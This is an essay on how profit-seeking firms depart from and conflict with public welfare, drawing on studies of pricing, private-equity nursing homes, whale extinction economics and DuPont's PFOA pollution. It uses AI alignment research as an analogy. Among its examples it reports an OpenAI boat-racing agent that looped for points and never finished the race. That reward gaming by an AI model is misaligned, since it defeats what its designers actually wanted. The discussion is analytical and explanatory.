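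Sidney Winter attacked the stronger version in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). Selection can spread a good habit only if firms keep it. A café that set the ideal price last summer by luck will not go on growing unless its way of setting prices is likely to get next summer right too. Success also changes the conditions that produced it. If the cafés with the best habits open more branches, rents rise and coffee prices fall, and their habits may no longer be the best ones. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, notes that Winter was trying to identify the circumstances in which selection would favour maximisers, and did not deny that such circumstances could exist.

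Firms that maximise profit can even be less likely to survive. Two equally good bakeries might each have a one in ten chance every year of a loss that would close a business without savings. One owner takes all the profit home each year, while the other builds up a reserve. The first bakery has about a 12 per cent chance (0.9^20) of still being open after twenty years. Its owner may have made the more profitable choice, since she had her money early and could invest it elsewhere, but among many such bakeries, most of those left after twenty years will belong to cautious savers. Henry Ford defended his large cash reserve in a similar way, saying he wanted to be "well fortified against emergencies".

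Selection brings firms close to maximum profit only if they can't waste much and still survive. A wheat farmer who sells at the market price may make a two per cent profit in a good year, so a mistake that costs him three per cent every year will ruin him. Ford could give up $48 million a year and still make money. The selection Alchian described therefore affects small firms in crowded markets most, while the companies that Stross and Chiang worried about are large and often have few rivals.

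### Managers with aims of their own

Even if owners want as much profit as possible, they have to rely on other people to earn it. Jensen and Meckling called the resulting costs agency costs, and divided them into what owners spend on watching managers, what managers spend on showing that they can be trusted, and the remaining loss. For example, the owner of six hotels might pay $40,000 a year for audits and have her managers spend $10,000 worth of time on reports. If the managers still waste $60,000 on favours and needless refurbishment, the agency costs come to $110,000.

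A careful owner may still leave some waste in place. If another $20,000 of auditing would save only $15,000, she does better to accept the waste. A company whose owner wants only profit can therefore still spend money in ways that she would never choose.

Managers who don't maximise profit have various other aims. Krugman's looters wanted money for themselves, but others want a bigger company to run, a friendly workplace or less trouble. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), Bertrand and Mullainathan studied American state laws that reduced the pressure on managers by making hostile takeovers harder. States passed these laws at different times, so they could compare companies covered by a new law with companies not yet covered. Once managers had this protection, wages rose, especially for white-collar staff. Companies closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, and productivity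 and profitability fell. The managers apparently used their protection more to avoid unpleasant decisions than to expand their companies.

The Craigslist judge concluded that Newmark and Buckmaster resented eBay for competing with them and adopted the poison pill to punish it, then justified it as a way to protect Craigslist's culture. He cited an earlier ruling that directors can be motivated not only by greed but also by "hatred, lust, envy, revenge", shame or pride.

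### How much profit firms give up

*Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2019) used checkout records to show that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charged nearly the same price for the same product in all their stores. Stores within a chain differ in how wealthy their customers are and how much competition they face, and a chain that maximised profit would charge more where shoppers care less about price. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated how sensitive each store's customers were to price, calculated the most profitable prices, and estimated that the median chain earned about $16 million a year less than it would have at those prices.

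The chains knew something about their markets, since differences in average prices between chains broadly fitted the profitable pattern. People in the industry explained uniform pricing mostly by managerial inertia and worry about the brand. Worry about the brand is easier to reconcile with maximising profit than inertia is. If shoppers would resent paying more than people across town, uniform prices might earn more over ten years than the model estimates.

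In *More than a Penny's Worth* (2023), a study of 3,500 products at 25 American chains, Strulov-Shlain found a different kind of mistake. Shoppers react to a rise from $4.99 to $5.00 as if it were more than twenty cents. Retailers clearly know this, because they use prices ending in 99, but they set prices as though the effect were much smaller than it is. He estimated that this loses them 1 to 4 per cent of their potential gross profit. A shop can survive for decades without noticing a loss of that size, but a perfect profit maximiser would avoid it.

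*Organizational Structure and Pricing* (2024), by Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, provides the most detailed look inside a single company, using internal data from a large American airline. The airline had an advanced pricing algorithm, but different departments supplied it with biased inputs, such as the list of possible fares and the demand forecasts. Hortaçsu and colleagues estimated how passengers responded to fares, then simulated correcting these errors. In the simulations, correcting one department's errors alone changed little, so a manager in either department might have seen little benefit from doing her own job better. Correcting the departments' errors together raised fares and revenue.

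Losses from poor management can be much larger than losses from poor pricing. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms received free consulting. The plants that adopted the recommended practices, such as tracking defects and stock, raised their productivity by 17 per cent in the first year compared with the others. The owners seem not to have adopted these practices earlier mainly because they did not know about them or doubted that the practices would be profitable. Divided loyalties had little to do with this failure, since an owner who badly wants profit can still be wrong about how to get it.

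These studies suggest that firms pursue profit but maximise it only roughly. The retailers charged roughly the right prices on average, and the airline paid for an elaborate system to raise revenue. But these firms looked for improvements close to their existing practices, kept rules that worked well enough, and missed gains that required several departments to change together. Such firms are likely to come closest to maximum profit when competition is tight, owners are watching and results arrive quickly, and to fall furthest short when they have a protected market or a controlling founder with other interests.

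### Whether an imperfect maximiser is safer

If the pursuit of profit can do harm, these shortcomings may limit the harm. In the simulations, coordinating the airline's departments raised revenue, but some travellers who had been flying because the airline set prices badly no longer flew. This increased deadweight loss, the value lost when people who would have gained from a trade no longer make it.

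But DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculate that the retailers' mistake, uniform pricing, may make poor households pay considerably more relative to rich ones than they would under the most profitable prices. A chain that pursued profit more competently would have charged less in its poorer stores. In both cases the company fell short of maximum profit, and whether customers gained depended on the mistake it made.

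Managers' freedom to depart from profit can also reduce harm or increase it. A chief executive can use it to install filters that the law does not require, or to keep a dangerous plant open to avoid a fight over closing it. Incompetence also causes harm that profits nobody, such as a chemical leak that ruins both the river and the company. A firm that maximised profit perfectly would prevent the leak if the leak would cost it more than the repairs, but it would also find every profitable way to pollute that an imperfect firm overlooks.

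Failing to fully maximise profit makes a firm safer mainly where the most profitable action is also very harmful and takes skill or single-mindedness to find. It protects much less against harm from obvious, well-tested ways of making money, such as selling cigarettes, which a mediocre company can do.

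## What it means for profit to be misaligned

Whether a company's profit is misaligned depends on whose interests one considers. Suppose a chemical company sells a cheap weedkiller that slowly seeps into the groundwater. Its owners make money, and the farmers who buy it grow better crops. But people in the next valley, who never bought the weedkiller, drink the contaminated water, and so will people born there in sixty years, who cannot object now.

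The pursuit of profit can harm even a company's owners. An owner may live in the valley, and the shareholder who sued Meta's directors feared that the company's profits would come at the expense of other companies in his portfolio. When managers pursue their own aims, the company pursues profit less effectively, but fixing that would not help the valley. Economists nevertheless have a well-known argument that profit can serve the public.

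### When profit serves everyone

Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu established the first welfare theorem in the 1950s. It applies to an economy with complete and perfectly competitive markets, where people buy what they like best of what they can afford and firms maximise profit at the going prices. Trade in such an economy leads to a Pareto-efficient outcome, in which no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, call this a form of alignment.

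To prove this, suppose another arrangement made Maria better off and nobody worse off. Maria could not have afforded her share of it at current prices, or she would have bought it already. Nobody else's share could be cheaper than what they have now, or they could have bought it and spent the money left over on something better. The new arrangement is therefore worth more, at those prices, than everything the economy now provides. To maximise profit, though, firms already produce the most valuable output they can, so the economy cannot produce the new arrangement.

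The argument depends on prices reflecting what other people give up. A baker who buys a sack of flour pays about what it was worth to the next person who wanted it, so her profit reflects that person's loss even if she has never met him. If everything people value has such a price, profit takes all of it into account.

Markets are complete when people can trade everything they care about, including future goods and effects on third parties. Nobody can buy cod today for delivery in 2060, so a trawler owner earns nothing from future diners by leaving young fish in the sea. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that people can't fully trade some things they value, such as fair treatment or caring for their own children.

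An externality is also a missing market. A dye works might save £10,000 a year by draining its waste into a river, at a cost of £30,000 to the laundry downstream. If the two could easily make a contract, the laundry would pay the works £20,000 to stop, and both would gain. If the harm falls instead on three hundred households who can't organise a payment, the works will probably keep draining its waste into the river.

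Market power lets a seller gain by supplying less. Suppose the only ferry to an island costs £2 per passenger to run. At a fare of £10, a hundred people cross each day and the owner makes £800. At £3, two hundred and fifty people would cross, but he would make only £250. So he charges £10, and 150 people who would have paid more than the £2 it costs to carry them stay at home.

Buyers also need good information. A roofer who uses cheap felt saves £500, and his customer won't find out for ten years. An honest roofer has to charge £500 more for what looks like the same roof, so he loses the job. More competition would make this worse, since honest firms would go out of business sooner.

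No real economy meets all these conditions, and most work in economics is about markets that fail them. The theorem gives no estimate of the damage when a condition almost holds, so it can't settle whether profit in an actual country is mostly aligned with the public's interests.

### Wants with money behind them

Even a perfect market would give some people's wants more weight than others'. Suppose a drug company can spend $300 million to develop either a cure for baldness or a cure for a deadly fever. Two million people would pay $500 each for the baldness cure. Another two million have the fever but can pay only $20 each. The baldness cure would bring in $1 billion and the fever cure $40 million, so the company develops the baldness cure. This can be Pareto efficient, because making the fever cure would leave someone else with less. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that the market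 maximises a weighted total of everyone's welfare, in which people who start with little have a low weight.

The second welfare theorem shows that a perfect market can, in principle, produce whatever final distribution a society prefers, provided the society first shares out property in the right way. Governments are then responsible for fairness, and firms are free to pursue profit. But if no government redistributes property, two million people can die of fever even when every firm behaves as the theorem requires.

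No company could be aligned with everyone, because people's values conflict. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that any coherent measure of the social good involves a collective judgement about which values to pursue, and that some people will disagree with that judgement. But a company that gives clean water less weight than villagers would like is at less fault than one that gives it none.

### A goal that leaves something out

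*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens when a goal leaves out something people value. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world but gives a robot a goal that includes only some of them. More of any feature is always better for the person, but the features compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum level. The robot keeps improving its score until no further improvement is possible, and nobody changes its goal.

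If the robot ever settles in one state, every feature left out of its goal will be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could reduce one of those features a little more, use the freed resources to increase a feature in its goal, and score higher.

That need not be a disaster, since the floor might be tolerable. But however low a level of welfare we choose, the robot will eventually push welfare below it if the floor of an omitted feature is low enough, whichever features its goal includes. The main theorem is that this holds if and only if, for every level of welfare, the set of possible states at least that good is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, this condition means that a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad.

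Diminishing returns are usually enough to produce this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the welfare gained per unit of resources used when the feature increases slightly. The theorem applies if each feature's sensitivity never rises and approaches zero as the feature grows, welfare and resource use are each sums over the features, and every extra unit of a feature uses at least some fixed minimum of resources.

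For example, suppose people care about a country's output and its clean air, and welfare is ln(output) + ln(clean air), where ln is the natural logarithm. The two amounts must sum to 10. The country starts with little output and a lot of clean air, and its firms pursue output alone.

| Output | Clean air | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 7 | 3.04 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.04 |
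| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The first extra unit of output adds 0.69 to welfare and subtracts 0.12 through lost air. By the halfway point, the next unit adds 0.18 and subtracts 0.22. Raising output from 9 to 9.9 adds less than 0.1 and subtracts 2.3. The firms behave the same way throughout, and people are at least as well off as at the start until output passes 9. Someone who looked at the record up to the halfway point would see that output and welfare had always risen together, and might reasonably but wrongly expect this to continue.

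Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a site that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of the content and the well-being of the community. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, while revenue is easy. Whichever two of the four the designers include in the goal, total welfare rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting level.

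### How well the theorem fits an economy

Unlike the robot's objective, profit depends partly on clean air. Tenants pay more for flats away from a smelter, and skilled staff may refuse to move to a filthy town. Suppose firms in the example maximised ln(output) + 0.1 × ln(clean air), so that air counted a tenth as much as output. They would stop at about 9.1 of output and 0.9 of air, where welfare is 2.11. Even this small weight on air prevents the collapse, but people still end up slightly worse off than they began.

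A law can also raise the minimum. If it required at least 2 units of clean air, firms would stop exactly there, at 8 and 2, as the theorem predicts. Welfare would be 2.77, well above the starting point.

Technology can allow more of both output and air. If a cleaner process raised the total from 10 to 20, the country could have 18 of output and 2 of air, and welfare would be 3.58, higher than was possible before. But if firms went on to 19.9 of output and 0.1 of air, welfare would fall to 0.69, so growth postpones the problem without removing it. Real firms also maximise only roughly, so they may stop early, but not necessarily before the harm begins.

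The assumption that nobody changes the goal fits worst, because governments tax, ban and subsidise things all the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that changing the goal can work. If the robot wastes nothing and its goal contains the features that currently have the highest sensitivity, small improvements in its score also improve welfare. The person can then keep updating the goal as conditions change. In the example, people would ask for output at first and stop asking for it at 5 and 5. Another solution is to forbid the robot to alter anything outside its goal, but it is hard to write a rule that covers a long list of things nobody has thought of.

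Updating the robot's goal works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't stop them from changing the goal. Firms often fail the second condition by lobbying against new rules. They sometimes fail the first, as when websites already had other ways to track visitors by the time the cookie law took effect. The theorem is therefore a poor forecast of where an economy will end up, but it explains why the pursuit of profit needs repeated correction even after a long run of good results.

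A goal can also fail by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent whose goal includes a small reward for reaching a useful intermediate state as well as a large one for the real objective. After collecting the large reward, the agent faces a very long wait in an ordinary state, so it earns more on average by staying at the intermediate state forever than by pursuing the objective. Similarly, a person who saves for retirement may come to enjoy watching the balance grow and never retire. An owner who wants profit for the sake of something else runs a similar risk if the company treats profit as an end in itself.

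### What stronger profit incentives did in nursing homes

Private equity firms raise money from investors, borrow a good deal more, and buy companies, which they typically sell after three to seven years. The managers keep a fifth of the gain. About 70 per cent of American nursing homes already operate for profit, so when private equity buys one, the main change is a stronger profit motive. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) compares homes bought by private equity only with other for-profit homes, so it is a fairly direct test of what a stronger profit motive does.

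Nursing homes fail several of the welfare theorem's conditions. Government programmes provide about three-quarters of their revenue, at fixed daily rates that don't depend on quality. Patients are frail, can't easily judge the care in advance, and tend to go to a home nearby.

Gupta and colleagues studied the records of 4.2 million short-stay nursing home patients on Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. Private equity firms had bought 1,674 of roughly 12,400 for-profit homes. The study compared each of these homes, before and after its purchase, with other homes in the same region and years. The death rate during the stay or in the following 90 days rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2 per cent of the average rate.

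However, the homes also began admitting healthier patients after the buyouts, including fewer with dementia, which would hide some of the harm. Gupta and colleagues accounted for this by using how far patients lived from a private-equity home. Patients are more likely to go to such a home if it is the nearest, a reason that has little to do with their health. Those who lived relatively near one and those who lived relatively far away had almost the same age, sex and medical risk, so distance worked somewhat like a lottery. On this comparison, going to a private-equity home raised the chance of death by about two percentage points, or 11 per cent of the average, which implies about 22,500 extra deaths over twelve years. *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, an earlier version of the study, put the figures at 10 per cent and 20,150.

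After the buyouts, nursing assistants, who do most of the washing, lifting and feeding, gave each patient about 3 per cent less time, while registered nurses gave about 10 per cent more. Patients at lower medical risk fared worst relative to their usual death rate, which makes sense if they needed an attentive assistant more than a skilled nurse. The homes' rents rose by 77 per cent and their interest payments more than tripled. Their reported income did not change, because investors made their money in other ways. The Carlyle Group bought the HCR ManorCare chain in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, mostly borrowed, and sold its buildings four years later for $6.1 billion. The chain then had to rent the buildings, and it entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2018.

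The finding has weaknesses. Gupta and colleagues use other research on staffing and deaths to calculate that the lost hours of care would add only about a quarter of a percentage point to mortality, which leaves most of the two-point increase unexplained. Buyers did not choose homes at random, and the study can only partly correct for that. Gupta and colleagues also cite Huang and Bowblis, who used a similar distance method on five chains in Ohio and found little decline in quality but did not look at deaths.

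In *At private equity-owned nursing homes, an "enormous" increase in death rates*, the American Investment Council, the industry's trade group, told CBS News that the study conflicted with other research, particularly on the COVID-19 pandemic. Some studies found that private-equity homes came through the pandemic as well as others or better. La Forgia and McDevitt (2025), in *How Should We Assess Quality of Health Care Services in Organizations*, object to generalising from nursing homes. They cite a review in which eight studies measured patients' health after private-equity purchases, and only the three on nursing homes found harm. They disclose joint projects supported by the American Investment Council. Bruch, Kannan and Song (2025), in *Response to "How Should We Assess Quality of Health Care Services"*, accuse them of reading the evidence selectively, mainly on hospitals. They add that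 La Forgia and McDevitt defend private equity in fertility clinics with a study, co-written by La Forgia, that attributed the improvement to chain ownership and not to private-equity money.

La Forgia and McDevitt are right that nursing homes are unusual, but this doesn't count against the result for nursing homes. Constantine Yannelis, one of Gupta's co-authors, would probably agree with them about other industries. He told Quartz (*Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates*) that "the incentive structure is misaligned" in these homes, but he told CBS News that private equity had been quite positive for restaurants, where customers can easily judge what they get.

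Differences among nursing homes support his explanation. *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition* (Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta) compared buyouts of homes where competition was strong and where it was weak. In the most competitive markets, private-equity owners increased spending on nursing staff by $2.08 per patient per day. In less competitive markets, they paid for extra registered nurses entirely by cutting other nursing staff. The pattern held even among homes bought in the same deal, so the buyers were probably not just choosing better homes in competitive markets.

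In December 2008 Medicare's administrators began rating each nursing home from one to five stars. Private-equity homes responded more strongly than others. They provided 17 per cent more time from registered nurses, whom the ratings favoured, and cut the time of licensed practical nurses by 5 per cent, because the ratings counted these nurses the same as cheaper assistants. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta measured staffing, not deaths, so they can't say whether competition would have saved the patients in Gupta's study. Still, the two studies together suggest that a stronger profit motive makes a firm respond more to what its customers and regulators can see and reward, and that patients are worse off when much of their care is not seen or rewarded.

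### Incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the goals people give to AI systems with contracts. A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every situation. Real contracts never do this, because people can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify some of the facts. A farmer who promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday probably won't think to add a term about hurricanes. Designers of AI have the same difficulty. When OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, the system circled the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such gaps as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

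A common remedy in economics is to sell the business to whoever runs it, so that the manager bears all its gains and losses. Private equity partly does this by giving managers a stake in the company. The remedy works well if everything that matters affects profit, but if some of it doesn't, a stronger incentive can do harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who argued for paying teachers a fixed salary instead of a bonus for test results, since a bonus would draw effort away from creative problem-solving and other things that tests miss. By the same logic, a nursing home may give better care when its owner has less reason to cut costs.

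Human contracts have gaps, but they work because law and custom fill them. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and someone leaves a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward depends only on the boxes. A human mover whose contract mentions only boxes will walk round the vase, because she knows she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would feel bad about breaking it. She can also tell when speed matters more than the vase, for instance if the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients need at once. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suspect that AI will be safe only if it learns to work out, as she does, what the people around it would condemn.

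Companies are somewhere between the robot and the mover. Friedman relied on law and "ethical custom" to limit the pursuit of profit, and both affect a company's profits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of Google, whose photo software labelled Black people as gorillas. The software's reward didn't account for the insult, but Google had reason to care because such a failure offends its customers, advertisers and staff. The staff may also object on principle, and if they can refuse an order, the company has a safeguard that the robot lacks.

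This protection is weakest for people who can't make a company pay. A nursing-home resident with dementia who waits an hour for help to the toilet is unlikely to sue, or to ever meet the fund managers who set the budget. Regulators can act on her behalf, but their rules have gaps. To receive Medicare payments, a home must have a registered nurse on duty for eight hours a day, but that requirement doesn't cover the assistants who would have helped her. After the buyouts, registered nurses worked more hours and assistants worked fewer.

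## How destroying something valuable can be profitable

The private-equity owners of a nursing home could gain by cutting care, but they still needed patients. In other cases, a business can profit by destroying what it makes its money from. In *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973), the mathematician Colin Clark set out conditions under which the sole owner of an animal population earns most by killing every animal. Whether the owner earns more by doing this or by preserving the animals, as a dairy farmer does with his herd, depends on how fast the population grows.

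### The whale as an investment

Suppose one company owns all the whales in an ocean, can kill as many as it likes at no cost, and gets the same price for each. The ocean can support 150,000 whales (its capacity, K). A small population grows by 5 per cent a year (r), but this rate falls as the ocean fills up. In the standard logistic model, S whales add rS(1 − S/K) whales each year. At 150,000 they add none, because births only replace deaths. The population grows fastest at 75,000, when it adds 1,875 whales a year.

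The owner also has a discount rate (d), the yearly percentage by which it marks down future gains. For a business this is roughly what its money could earn elsewhere. Suppose it kills all but S whales now, invests the proceeds, and from then on takes only each year's growth. Counted in whales, its yearly income is

d(K − S) + rS(1 − S/K)

The first part is the return on the money from the whales it has sold, and the second is the yearly catch. Keeping one more whale costs the owner d in returns and adds r(1 − 2S/K) to the catch. Income is highest where these are equal, so the best number to keep is

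S = (K/2)(1 − d/r)

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, this comes to 75,000 × 0.4, or 30,000 whales. The owner kills 120,000 at once, which brings in returns equivalent to 3,600 whales a year, and catches another 1,200 a year, for a total of 4,800. The total would be only 4,125 if the owner kept 75,000 whales to get the largest yearly catch, and 4,500 if it killed them all.

At a discount rate of 5 per cent, killing all the whales yields 7,500, while keeping 30,000 yields only 7,200. The whale population can't grow by more than 5 per cent a year, so an owner who can earn at least that much elsewhere does best to keep none. A herring stock that could grow by 50 per cent a year would be much safer, because at the same discount rate its owner would keep it at 45 per cent of capacity.

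The owner in this example is careful and knows the biology exactly. It also bears the whole loss of future catches itself, so there need be no externality. Other people might well value living whales, but even if nobody did, it would be odd to call the whales worthless, because they are still an investment that pays off slowly.

### Rising costs and open access

Whales are harder to find when few are left. Suppose a whale sells for $10,000 and costs $1,000 to catch when there are 150,000 whales, and the cost doubles each time the population halves. When only 15,000 are left, catching a whale costs as much as it sells for. A sole owner would stop well before that, because each whale it spares also makes the others cheaper to catch.

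| Discount rate | Whales kept if hunting is free | Whales kept if costs rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75,000 | 82,500 |
| 3% | 30,000 | about 51,000 |
| 5% | 0 | 37,500 |
| 10% | 0 | about 24,500 |

As animals become scarcer, the rising cost of catching them protects the last ones only if it exceeds their sale price. It may give little protection to animals that gather on one beach to breed, or to a species whose price climbs as it gets rarer. Ships already hunting another species of whale can also catch rare whales at little extra cost. In Clark's model, if even the last animal can be caught at a profit, extinction is the most profitable plan whenever the discount rate is more than twice the population's growth rate.

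Sole ownership is still better for the whales than open access, in which anyone may hunt. Under open access, a crew that spares a whale leaves it for the next crew, so nobody gains by waiting. Hunting continues until the catch no longer covers its costs, which in this example happens at 15,000 whales whatever the discount rate. Fisheries economists call this the bionomic equilibrium and use it as the benchmark of mismanagement (Munro and Sumaila, 2015, *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*). But the higher a sole owner's discount rate, the closer it comes to the same result. An owner that cared only about this season would immediately hunt the population down to 15,000.

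The history of whaling is weak evidence for Clark's claim about owners, because fleets from many countries hunted in waters that nobody owned, and the Soviet fleet did great damage without seeking profit. His result is mainly a warning about the popular remedy of giving a threatened resource a private owner and trusting him to look after it.

The simplest version of the model also omits factors that can help or hurt the whales. Selling 120,000 whales at once, for example, would ruin the price. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser let the benefit vary with the size of the harvest in a similar way. They found that an interest rate above the species' growth potential makes extinction optimal only if the initial stock is small. Expected price rises also help the whales. An owner who discounts at 6 per cent but expects whale prices to rise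 by 2 per cent a year should act as though the discount rate were 4 per cent, and keep 15,000 whales instead of none.

But the logistic model assumes that even a handful of whales will recover, whereas many species need some minimum number to survive. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, showed that for such species extinction is the most profitable plan at any discount rate, provided the starting stock is small enough. The species most at risk from a profit-maximising owner are therefore those that earlier hunters have already depleted.

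The same reasoning applies outside biology. A soup company with a trusted brand can switch to cheaper ingredients and charge the old price until its customers notice. Suppose looking after the brand earns the company 4 per cent a year of the sum it could make by running the brand down. If it could invest that sum elsewhere at 8 per cent, it would make more money by running the brand down.

### What DuPont knew in 1984

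The whale owner at least bears the loss of the whales. A company can profitably do much more damage if the loss falls on others and it is unlikely to be made to pay. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026; first circulated in 2017) reconstructs such a case from thousands of internal documents that came out in lawsuits against the chemical company DuPont.

From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used the chemical PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid) to make Teflon, the non-stick coating. By 2003, its Washington Works plant in West Virginia had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA through smokestacks, pipes into the Ohio River, and landfills that leaked into drinking wells. PFOA does not break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood.

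By the early 1960s, DuPont's scientists had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1978 the company's doctor noticed raised liver enzymes in workers' blood, and a year later its laboratory reported that PFOA killed dogs. In 1981 DuPont's supplier, 3M, warned of eye and nostril defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored seven pregnant workers, and two of their babies had defects of the eyes and nostrils. Seven births are too few to prove much, but under DuPont's own guidelines, a rate of one in five was alarming. The company moved women out of the PFOA unit but told neither the authorities nor nearby residents.

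In 1984 DuPont sent employees to quietly collect local tap water, and the samples contained PFOA. That May, nine heads of business units met with the chief toxicologist and other staff. They could stop using PFOA, keep using it but install an incinerator to cut emissions, or carry on as before. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping, but DuPont carried on and more than doubled its production.

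### Why polluting paid

According to a memo of the meeting, the incinerator would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales calculate that the present value of these costs in 1984, counting every future year, was $18.8 million. They estimate the harm from polluting without it at $369 million or more. That figure covers only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts, leaves out environmental damage, and uses the low end of most of the medical estimates. Stopping altogether would have cost DuPont about $1.1 billion in profits, so on these figures the incinerator was clearly the best choice for society.

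For DuPont, the relevant cost was the penalty it expected and not the harm. If B is what the company saves by polluting, π the chance that someone detects it and makes it pay, L the legal penalty and R the loss of business from a damaged reputation, polluting pays when

B > π(L + R)

DuPont paid about $1.1 billion in penalties and settlements up to 2017, nearly all of it more than twenty years after the meeting. Shapira and Zingales discount those payments at 9.8 per cent a year, the return on safe government debt at the time, which makes them worth about $100 million in 1984. If R is zero, spending $18.8 million to avoid a $100 million penalty was worth it only if the chance of having to pay was above 19 per cent. Stopping production would not have been worth it even if punishment had been certain.

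The managers may well have thought the chance was lower than 19 per cent. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered chemical companies reduced penalties if they reported risks late. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years together. Shapira and Zingales also list four pieces of bad luck that DuPont could hardly have foreseen:

- A farming family called the Tennants, whose cattle had died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill, found through a family connection a lawyer, Robert Bilott, who normally defended chemical companies and knew what to look for.
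- One of DuPont's own lawyers wrote candid emails about PFOA, not realising that the company's servers kept them.
- West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people who were exposed to a hazard claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
- Bilott's team spent $70 million of settlement money on a health study, offering residents $400 each for a blood test and an interview, and about 65,000 people took part.

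If each of these events had an even chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 6 per cent. This estimate is the weakest part of the argument. Any particular route to discovery looks unlikely afterwards, but there may have been others, and the chance that at least one would succeed is higher than the chance of the one that did. For example, a 3M employee had reported concerns about PFOA to the regulator, which led 3M to announce that it was phasing the chemical out. Without that announcement, Bilott might never have heard of the chemical. Still, DuPont polluted for half a century before anyone outside the company held it accountable for PFOA, so its managers are unlikely to have felt much at risk.

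There is also no document in which they did this calculation. The memo of the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that low exposure was not a health hazard, and it left out important findings. The managers may therefore have believed what suited them and never weighed the harm against the profit. This made little difference to the residents, because a company that does not look closely at a profitable chemical can end up with the same policy as one that has calculated the odds. DuPont chose not to look closely. When its scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

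### Why the courts, regulators and public opinion failed

Delay weakened the threat of lawsuits more than anything else. At a discount rate of 9.8 per cent, the $670 million that DuPont agreed to pay in 2017 was worth only about $31 million in 1984. The smaller sums it agreed to pay in 2005 were worth about twice that. Interest rates were unusually high in 1984. At 5 per cent, the same payments would have been worth roughly three times as much, but so would the future costs of running the incinerator. Shapira and Zingales calculate that if every payment had come ten years earlier, the penalties would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and polluting would have been profitable only if the chance of punishment was below 7.4 per cent.

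DuPont helped cause the delay. One of its lawyers ran workshops on how to avoid leaving a paper trail, and executives had to return numbered copies of a 1994 memo for shredding. The health study that linked PFOA to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer, did not come out until 2012. The 2017 payment settled 3,500 residents' claims.

The bill has continued to grow. In 2023 DuPont and two companies that came out of it, Chemours and Corteva, agreed to pay American water suppliers $1.185 billion over PFOA and related chemicals. In 2024 the EPA classed PFOA as a hazardous substance, which opened the way to further lawsuits over clean-up costs. In 2025 the three companies agreed to pay New Jersey $875 million over twenty-five years and to clean up old factory sites. Shapira and Zingales wrote in 2026 that the final total was still uncertain. But these sums cover pollution far from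 the West Virginia plant, and they come so late that they barely affect the calculation. Even if DuPont had foreseen the whole 2023 settlement, it would have been worth only about $31 million when discounted to 1984, and including it lowers the break-even chance from 19 per cent to about 14.

Regulators might have acted sooner, but they depended on DuPont for information. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont helped shape, in effect treated chemicals already in use as safe. The EPA could demand tests only if it had evidence of substantial risk, and that evidence was most likely to come from the manufacturer. DuPont reported PFOA under several different names. When measurements near the plant exceeded DuPont's own safety guideline of one part per billion, the guideline rose to 150 parts per billion. A state official who signed an agreement with DuPont later went to work for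 the consultants DuPont had hired to carry it out. DuPont also hired two former senior EPA officials to deal with the agency.

Damage to reputation also came too late. Of the twenty-nine people on DuPont's board in 1984, nineteen had died or retired by 2003, when newspapers began to cover the story seriously. Shapira and Zingales searched for coverage that named the directors or business executives involved and found none that tied them to the scandal. Chad Holliday, chief executive for most of the 2000s, wrote a book on sustainable development and later chaired Bank of America. Near the plant, where DuPont was the biggest employer, people shunned the Tennants at church, and local journalists refused to cover the story.

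The safeguards are supposed to cover for one another, but all of them depended on facts that DuPont held. Shapira and Zingales conclude that the threat to a company's reputation deters harm that is immediate, concentrated and certain, but not harm that is delayed, dispersed and only probable. They chose DuPont because it seemed an unlikely offender, with a distinguished board and a reputation for long-term thinking. One case can't show how common such decisions are, but this one makes it hard to blame them on disreputable companies.

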